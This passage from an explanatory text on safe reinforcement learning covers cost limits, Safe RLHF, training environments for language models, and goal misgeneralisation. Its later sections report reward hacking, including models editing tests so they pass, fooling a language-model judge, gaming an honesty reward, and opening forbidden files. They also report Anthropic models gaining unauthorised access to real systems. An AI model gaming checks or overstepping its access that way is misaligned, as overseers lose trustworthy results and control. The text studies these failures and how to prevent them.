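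In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) try to reduce these swings. They attribute them partly to the fall in λ once a policy becomes safe, which allows the pursuit of reward to push the policy back over the limit. They also suspect that estimates learned mostly from unsafe behaviour are unreliable when the policy becomes safe. Whenever the predicted cost of an action is too high, their algorithm tries small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards a changed version with a lower predicted cost. They report far fewer violations and smaller swings, with similar or better returns.

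The environment affects how large λ can usefully be. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest value that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a simple grid called DarkRoom, 10 in two of the robot tasks and 30 in the other two. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also says that older Lagrangian methods need retuning for each environment. Its own method divides the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause drastic changes in the policy.

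### When the hazard doubles

Suppose a developer trains the equal mixture, freezes it and deploys the robot. The hazard on the fast route then doubles, which raises the route's expected cost from 0.2 to 0.4. The policy's expected cost is now 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the limit. The limit applied to the policy's cost in the training environment, and nothing enforces it after deployment.

A robot retrained with the same limit would take the fast route a quarter of the time and earn a reward of 7. The penalty at which the two routes tie would fall from 20 to 10, so a robot retrained with a fixed penalty of 15 would switch from always taking the fast route to always taking the slow one. It would stay within the limit but earn 1 less reward than the robot retrained with the limit.

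Another option is to keep adjusting λ while the policy is in use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes λ part of the policy's input, so that the alternation in the table becomes the intended behaviour. After the hazard doubles, each trip on the fast route exceeds the limit by 0.3 and each trip on the slow route falls below it by 0.1, so a robot using this method would settle into taking the fast route on one trip in four. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also updates λ in deployment. Both methods need a way to measure the cost during deployment, and they react only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

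### What counts as a cost

A benchmark's designer also has to decide what the cost measures. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) has simulated robots that move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) maintains and extends it, and includes tasks with a speed limit. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduced Safety-MuJoCo, which adapts a standard set of simulated walking, running and reaching robots.

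| Benchmark | Typical reward | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reaching a goal, moving a box | Entering a forbidden area, hitting an obstacle |
| Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks | Running fast | 1 for each step above the speed limit |
| Safety-MuJoCo Walker | Running fast | Energy use |
| Safety-MuJoCo Hopper | Running fast | Energy use, plus 1 when the body's position, height or angle is out of range |
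| Safety-MuJoCo HalfCheetah | Matching a target speed | Distance from a set height |

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) notes that in the Safety Gym tasks a violation may either add cost or end the episode. Ending the episode can itself change which behaviour is best, as the pit example showed.

Each definition leaves something out. In the speed tasks, a step just above the speed limit adds the same cost as a step far above it. If the limit on total cost is 25, a robot can exceed the speed limit by any amount for 25 steps. For the Walker robot, Gu and colleagues define the cost as a weighted sum of the squared actions, which measures effort, so a robot that saves energy can have a low cost even if it falls over. Their HalfCheetah formula uses only the robot's height, although their explanation of it refers to speed. Two algorithms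 could both be "safe" on these benchmarks without avoiding any of the same harms.

Adding different harms together also sets how much of one harm counts as much as another. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses separate costs for a restricted area that a robot can drive through and an obstacle that stops it. If the two costs were added together, a long enough drive through the restricted area would count as much as a crash.

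### Average, tail and every run

A limit on average cost allows bad runs as long as enough good ones offset them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of harm and limits that must hold in every state. Enwerem and colleagues use another kind, a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 1%.

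Consider a robot that scrapes a wall lightly on every run, at a cost of 0.1, and another that has a serious crash on one run in a hundred, at a cost of 10:

| | Average cost | Average of the worst 1% | Runs with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light scrape every time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Rare crash | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

A limit on average cost does not distinguish between the two robots. A limit on tail cost favours the first, and a limit on the chance of any cost favours the second. Both robots break a rule that no run may have any cost.

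Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the only sensible limit when the cost stands for a catastrophe. They compared 11 algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the limit set to 0, training each for 20 million steps and repeating the training five times. In one of the harder tasks, Point Goal, a simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards. Five of the algorithms did as follows:

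| Algorithm | Episodes with no violation | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

None of them came close to meeting the limit, and the safest had a negative return. CPO is designed to keep every update within the limit. When that isn't possible, its updates serve only to lower the cost, without regard to the reward, until the cost has come down. Wagner and colleagues found that this often produces a cautious policy that does little of the task. Each update in their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, aims for 75% of the largest cost reduction available at that point, which leaves some room to improve the reward. On easier tasks, it had no violations in 99% of episodes when a car had to drive in a circle and in nearly all episodes of a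 speed task. But no algorithm was almost perfectly safe on the harder tasks.

The results also show that a policy can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its episodes include violations. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as an example of the limits that most earlier work used on Safety-Gymnasium. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, which is under that limit, but about a third of its episodes included a violation. Those episodes must have had an average cost of roughly 56.

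A zero limit is a problem for Lagrangian methods. Because costs are never negative, J_c − 0 can't be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ starts too low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays overcautious. Raising the limit didn't solve this. When Wagner and colleagues allowed the other algorithms a cost of 15, the resulting policies were much less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but the policies were clearly less safe.

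### Safety during training

All these figures measure a policy's safety at the end of training. With the Lagrangian method, the policy can be very unsafe before then, because λ rises only when the policy breaks the limit. In the two-route example, the robot took the fast route four times in a row before it tried the slow one. On two of their tasks, Gu and colleagues ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration.

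This is reasonable in a simulator, and Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting. It would not be reasonable for a robot learning among people. One alternative is a shield, a separate program that blocks or replaces dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. A shield usually needs an accurate model of the environment, which the designer often lacks. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards in deployment even for finished policies.

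### The case for a single reward

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that a separate cost is unnecessary. A cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and a constrained problem needs both, along with a new learning objective. They appeal to the reward hypothesis and look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as possible, whatever its other rewards are.

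They consider environments where entering an unsafe state ends the episode. The penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end an episode, not counting policies that might never end one. The controllability C is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. If the ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the "Minmax penalty" is the lower of R_min and

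(R_min − R_max) × D / C

If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this number, every optimal policy minimises the chance of entering one. D accounts for the pit example, where the necessary penalty grew with the distance to the goal. Dividing by C accounts for chance, because when a safer policy reduces the risk only slightly, the penalty has to be large to outweigh the other rewards.

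A milder penalty doesn't always make the best policy unsafe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that it does. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can step either to a safe goal worth 1 or into a hazard. The formula gives a penalty of −1 for the hazard, but the agent would choose the goal even if the penalty were −0.5.

Calculating D and C requires full knowledge of the environment, so their algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It subtracts the highest value estimate so far from the lowest and uses the result as the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. They tested this on a modified Safety Gym task in which a robot moves to a series of goals and any collision ends the episode. Two constrained algorithms, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, had fairly high failure rates even with the cost limit at 0. With the Minmax penalty, the robot failed far less often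 and still learned the task, though its returns were lower.

This is good evidence that a penalty can beat particular constrained algorithms when the aim is to avoid harm as far as possible, but it doesn't show that a penalty can replace a limit. We can apply the formula to the two routes by treating each trip as a single step with rewards between 0 and 10, and the cost as a 20% chance of an accident that ends the episode. D is then 1 and C is 0.2, so the Minmax penalty is −50. The fast route is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the robot always takes the slow one and earns 6, although the designer was willing to accept enough risk for it to earn 8.

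Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes agents very risk-averse and does not yet distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby. It also doesn't cover harms that leave the episode running, such as energy use or speeding.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes a middle position by enlarging the state so that the reward can penalise any run whose total cost exceeds the limit. With suitable penalties, this method can enforce limits on average cost, tail risk or the worst case. For example, an infinite penalty rules out every policy that has any chance of exceeding the limit. A single reward can therefore do more than the two-route example suggests, but the designer still has to measure the cost, choose the limit and build both into the environment.

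The choice depends mainly on whether the designer can name an acceptable amount of harm. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that penalties suit mild preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. Jerky movement is one example. A penalty also suits damage with a known price, such as a broken vase that can be replaced. A separate cost is better when the designer has a limit in mind, such as one collision a month, because they can state it directly and don't have to retune a penalty whenever the environment changes. For a catastrophe, either a zero limit or a sufficiently large penalty expresses the goal of making the risk as low as possible. On current evidence, neither reliably achieves that goal in difficult environments, so the system also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

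### Separate rewards and costs for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice, because the most helpful answer to a request can also be the most harmful. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied the Lagrangian method to this problem in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's answers.

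Their annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so nobody had to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a more helpful answer. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model was trained to score safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it. Training then raised the average reward while adjusting λ to keep the average cost under a limit.

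The limit again applies to an average, this time over prompts. If a model needlessly refuses a harmless request (a cost of −3) and gives a dangerous answer to another request (a cost of 2), its average cost is −0.5. It therefore stays within a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng et al., 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and applies the limit to each prompt instead. Both methods still rely on a learned model to measure harm, so a dangerous answer that this model scores as safe adds nothing to the cost.

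## What serves as environment and reward when a language model is trained?

In Safe RLHF, the environment is little more than a prompt and two models that score the answer. Developers now also train language models on longer tasks, such as repairing a program or organising a calendar, which require an environment the model can act on. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a training stage in which its model MAI-Thinking-1 learns from feedback on specific tasks, uses tools to interact with environments, and follows signals about human preferences and safety.

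When a program can check the result, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program checks only what its author wrote it to check, so the reward can differ from the intended goal, just as it can in a boat-racing game.

### The parts of an environment

Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes a coding task called prove-your-work, which has the usual five parts:

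- The prompt asks the model to write three functions that put software version numbers in order. The model may change only one file, and it must end with a short report on whether the tests pass.
- The tools let the model run a command, write a file or declare that it has finished. It sees at most 12,000 characters of each command's output.
- The sandbox is a container, an isolated set of files and programs. It holds the code, its documentation and 17 tests, and has no route to the internet.
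- The stopping rule ends the episode when the model declares that it has finished, or after 24 turns or 1,200 seconds. A model that runs out of time gets three more turns to write its report.
- The grader examines the result after the episode and returns 1 or 0.

In terms of the Markov decision process, the state is the text so far plus everything in the sandbox, only part of which the model sees. An action can be a whole command or a single token, which is the word or piece of a word the model produces at each step. The reward usually comes only at the end and isn't discounted, so a slow solution gets the same reward as a quick one, as in the maze.

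Mistakes can lie outside the grader, because the other parts of the environment also affect which behaviour earns a reward. If an honest solution to a task takes 30 turns and the limit is 24, only shortcuts can succeed. The sandbox's clock can matter just as much. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, built at Meta for testing and training models. Time in the simulation passes while the model thinks. On tasks with deadlines, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a success rate of 0%, which rose to 34.4% when thinking took no simulated time.

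### From prompt to weight update

Suppose a developer trains a model on Ghosh's task with a simpler grader, which runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass. One of the 17 tests has a fault, so the developer leaves it out for now. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The training program starts eight copies of the sandbox and gives the model the same prompt in each. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the eight attempts differ.
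2. In each copy, the model writes some reasoning and a command. A program called the harness runs the command and adds its output to the text that the model sees. This repeats until the stopping rule ends the attempt.
3. The grader runs the 16 tests on the final files and returns a score, r.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage, A.
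5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the last two steps are

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8

change in weights ∝ Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ), summed over the eight attempts

Here yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, π(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to it, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. This is the core of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method. Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores.

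Now suppose that two of the eight attempts pass. In one, the model wrote correct functions. In the other, it edited the test files so that they pass no matter what the functions return. The average score is 2/8 = 0.25, so both passing attempts have an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the six failures have −0.25. The update therefore strengthens the cheating attempt as much as the honest one.

Next, the developer puts the 17th test back. It compares the functions' output with a stored list in which version 1.0.post1 comes before 1.0.post1.dev1, while the documentation requires the opposite order. Every correct set of functions fails this test, so an honest attempt can't earn the reward. If one of the eight attempts passes by editing the tests, the average reward is 0.125 and that attempt's advantage is +0.875. The other seven each have an advantage of −0.125, including any with correct functions.

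| Outcome of the eight attempts | Average score | Correct, honest attempt | Cheating attempt | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest pass, one cheating pass | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Impossible task, one cheating pass | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Impossible task, no cheating | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Seven honest passes, one cheating pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

An impossible task therefore has no effect on the weights until an attempt passes by cheating, and then training reinforces only the cheat. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. In versions that divide by the standard deviation, a single pass has an advantage of about 2.6, while two passes have an advantage of 1.7 each. An easy task doesn't discourage cheating either, since a cheat that passes alongside seven honest solutions has an advantage of zero (last row).

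In this method, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the update strengthens the cheating attempt's careful reading of the documentation along with its edit to the tests. Over many tasks, this can favour the cheat, because honest solutions to different problems may have little in common, while the same edit works wherever the tests can be changed.

Ghosh included the contradictory test on purpose. His grader checks the functions separately, doesn't require all 17 tests to pass, and rewards a model for truthfully reporting that one test failed.

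### Five common defects

Tests can accept wrong answers. A function that stores the expected answers to all sixteen tests could pass them without sorting anything. Tests of the final result also can't detect a rule broken along the way. In another of Ghosh's tasks, the model must replace a leaked key in a simulated cloud service without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5) opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, which a grader that examined only the final state would have missed. In all 11, the models had searched the whole repository for the leaked key, so carelessness explains the violations as well as intent does. When Ghosh added a paragraph restating the rule for that step and saying that filtering the search's output didn't make the search allowed, the count fell to 0 of 24.

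Tests can also reject right answers. The grader in Gaia2 accepts only one set of changes for each task, so a model that sends the right message through the Messages app fails if the reference solution used the Chats app. Suppose three of eight attempts are correct but the grader accepts only one of them. The other two have an advantage of −0.125, the same as the five incorrect attempts, and training pushes the model towards whatever distinguished the accepted attempt.

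Leaked solutions are common in coding tasks built from real software projects. The designer takes a project as it was before a bug was fixed and asks the model to fix the bug. But the project's files usually come with a history of changes, recorded by the program Git. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that unless the designer cleans this history, it runs up to the day someone copied the project, so the model can search it for the bug and read the real fix. Poolside, which develops coding models, found this flaw in two public benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, after others had reported it in SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-PolyBench's published containers no longer had the flaw, but the code that builds them still did. In a fourth benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the other branches of the history had been deleted, but some remaining tags could still lead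 to the solution.

The US standards agency NIST describes the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, where users noticed agents looking up later versions of the code. NIST also reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching online for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. These are tests of finished models, but developers build training environments from the same materials. Ghosh's example is SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks from 11 real Python projects and rewards an agent when the project's tests pass.

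Some tasks are impossible because their tests contradict the instructions, or because they depend on a missing file or a server that is switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents will often look for a workaround when they can't complete a task. Researchers sometimes make tasks impossible deliberately, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. If an agent passes an impossible task during training, it is rewarded for cheating.

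Finally, the grader may share the agent's workspace. The tests may sit in a folder that the agent can edit, or the grader may run the agent's code in its own process, where that code can redefine the function that runs the tests. Changing the tests or that function is reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, like the bucket in the tomato garden. Ghosh cites earlier reports of leading models tampering with scoring code and subverting tests during training.

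The defects are worse in combination. If a task is impossible but the agent cannot tamper with the grader, and the grader accepts only right answers, every attempt scores 0 and the developer wastes some computing time. If the task is impossible and the agent can edit the tests, the environment rewards only cheating.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

A grader can reward the wrong behaviour even when the agent has no way to tamper with it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using logic puzzles about trains. The model receives a description of some trains and their cars, including which trains go east and which go west. It has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

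Differently worded rules can be equivalent, so comparing the answer with a reference text would reject some correct answers. The usual grader applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it gives each one the right direction. However, this grader also accepts an answer that just lists every eastbound train ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on) and contains no rule.

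To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties the same, and graded the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary grader but failed after the renaming.

| Models and tasks | Shortcuts |
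|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, all levels | 0 |
| All models, complexity levels 1–10 | 40 |
| All models, complexity levels 11–20 | 458 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 84 |

All the shortcuts came from the GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained with verifiable rewards. This is weak evidence that the training caused the shortcuts, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

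A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two identical base models with the published Olmo 3 method and changed only the grader. Partway through training with the ordinary grader, a gap opened between the model's score and the score it would have received after renaming, and the gap kept growing. For the model trained with the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero. So at least in these puzzles, training with a grader that accepts lists is enough to make a model write lists.

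The rise with difficulty is consistent with training on eight attempts per puzzle. Few honest attempts at a hard puzzle find the rule, so most of the passing answers that training could reinforce would be lists. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, or another. Helff and colleagues suspect that training also encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. But the task required a rule, so a model might write its list as one only to meet that requirement.

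The study covers only one kind of puzzle, and renaming detects only answers that depend on names. A rule about colours would pass both graders if it happened to fit the trains in the puzzle, even if it had nothing to do with the intended pattern.

### The model that judged the messages

Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. An email can be worded correctly in many ways, for example, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. Gaia2 combines the two methods. For each task, people wrote down the smallest set of changes to the phone's contents that would complete it. A program checks that the agent made those changes in an acceptable order and at the right time, and that details such as an email's identification number match exactly. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges the wording of messages.

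Froger and colleagues compared this grader with a simpler one, in which the same language model judged the whole episode alone. They used 450 episodes that people had labelled by hand:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of accepted episodes that were correct | Share of correct episodes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Program and language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

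About 47 of every 100 episodes that the language model alone accepted were failures. A developer who used it as a reward would have reinforced failures almost as often as successes. The combined grader made far fewer of these errors.

Even so, when Froger and colleagues used an early version of the combined grader as the reward in training, the agent learned to fool it. This happened in search tasks, where the agent has to find something out and the only change it makes is to send the user an answer. The program has little to check in these tasks, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the language model judges one message.

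In the published example, the user asked which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The agent's message announced a result but gave a long stretch of template code full of nested conditions instead of a name. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no usable information. During training, the agent put increasingly complex code into its messages, which Froger and colleagues say overwhelmed the judge. An additional check on message style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

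The account is brief and gives no rate, but it shows a limit of measuring a grader on a fixed sample. The 450 episodes came from agents running on various models. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so it can produce messages unlike any in such a sample. A grader error that affects one ordinary message in a million may be harmless in a test, but once an attempt happens to trigger it and earns a reward, the agent may learn to trigger it routinely.

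### How common are the defects?

Anthropic published the fullest account from a leading developer in August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had learned in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before this behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

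By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and flaws appeared faster than staff could remove them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

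This figure counts environments, so it doesn't measure what share of the training rewards went to cheating. Some of the flagged environments were merely broken, and a model learns nothing from a task that it can't pass by any means. But Anthropic had already been filtering its environments for several model generations, so the share before any filtering was presumably higher. Anthropic also admits that its checks missed some flaws altogether, and that human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It had enough hackable environments to deliberately train a model on 80 of them, to study what else it would learn from them besides the task.

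Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had given the grader the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so the reward depended partly on it. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of affected environments at 8%, and argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of the grader's input would probably have found the fault. If 8% of samples have it, the chance that 100 of them include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000, but the inspector would still have to know what to look for.

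The reported figure is much higher for the reinforcement learning environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published for its MiMo-V2.6 models, which it released in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that two thirds of these environments had leaks in their Git logs. The figure appears to come from an audit by the evaluation company Vals AI, to which they link.

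The two-thirds and 10% figures measure different things. Xiaomi's covers one defect in one published collection, while Anthropic's covers every kind of problem in the environments it was using. A model may also not have used a leak that was available to it, so to know how much the leak affected training, one would need to know in how many of the rewarded attempts the model had read the history.

Xiaomi did check the tasks for an earlier model in at least one way. *MiMo* (2025), the company's report on a model trained with 130,000 mathematics and programming problems, describes dropping programming problems whose reference solution failed the tests. This check removes tasks with contradictory tests, like the 17th test in Ghosh's example. It can't detect a leaked solution, because the reference solution passes whether or not the model can find a copy of it.

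### Environments from outside vendors

Developers get some of their environments from outside vendors. CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, say that domestic data vendors supply Chinese laboratories with unreliable environments. They report, based on conversations with employees, that the laboratories assign few people to checking the environments, partly because project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities and partly because checking slows development. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They don't give a defect rate for any vendor, and they have an interest in the problem being serious because they are raising money to audit such environments.

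Ghosh's organisation, Cygnux Labs, published three tasks and offers companies 18 more under a commercial licence. He releases a task only if its grader gives 1 to honest solutions and 0 to a set of scripted cheats. In 127 episodes on eight of his hardened tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the grader rewarded. This suggests that a careful vendor can build environments that a current model doesn't exploit, although the evidence comes from the seller and the model wasn't trained against the graders in these episodes.

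An outside environment can also fail in ways unrelated to its grader. In three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models were doing cybersecurity evaluations in environments run by another organisation. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic blames its models' recklessness and motivated reasoning as well as the faulty setup, and admits it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

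## Why can behaviour that was right in training fail in deployment?

A policy can fail when its environment changes, even if the grader is accurate and the sandbox has no leaks. Training rewards a policy only for its actions in the situations that arise during training. Two goals that lead to the same actions in all of those situations earn the same reward, so training may instil either one.

Suppose every can in the can-collecting robot's training office is red. A robot that collects cans and a robot that collects red objects would then have the same return. In a new office with blue cans and red staplers, the second robot would collect the staplers. The reward function was correct, since it counted cans. This differs from reward hacking, where the policy scores well on the training reward, as the boat did by circling for points. The robot collecting staplers would score badly on its training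 reward if that reward were still computed in the new office.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

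This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remained competent but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or died in the new levels would have had a failure of capability instead. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function, or it was a "device" that reacted to what it observed without any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

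p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The method compares the probabilities of the path under the two explanations. In a small grid, it gave a policy that walked to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of having a goal, and one that mostly moved at random a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates values, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training run had therefore produced one substitute for the coin in the agent's behaviour and a different one in the critic's estimates.

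A correct reward in the new environment doesn't help a policy that has stopped learning from rewards. In an example from DeepMind (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

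### How much variety is enough?

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

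*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. If the coin is worth 10 and is misplaced in 2% of levels, an agent that misses it in all of them lowers its average reward by only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so training to maximise the average does little to change its behaviour. Training can instead minimise the largest regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. Missing the coin gives a regret of up to 10, however rare such levels are. Regret-based training methods look for high-regret levels and use them more often. These methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it. They also depend on the environment being able to produce levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses reward. If the level generator can only put the coin beside the wall, running to the end never produces any regret.

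A policy could also keep learning after the change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent continued to train on the new levels without reward information from them and learned to go for the coin.

### Which goal does the agent learn?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or offer more frequent success. In another of their games, an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

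Language models can be distracted by objects that resemble useful ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black diamonds in small mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They found that shape usually mattered more than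 colour.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in other pairs about 90% of the time. The choices also depended on the agent's training history. Most agents had trained on one goal and then on another, and they still valued features of the first goal after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore significantly change what an agent preferred. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences well from the training history, but they tested it only in these mazes.

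### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with group relative policy optimisation. In one training setup the correct answer was always option A, and in the other they shuffled the options. The rewards were accurate in both setups, but in the first a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

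They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 67% correctly after training with shuffled options. After training in which A was always correct, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

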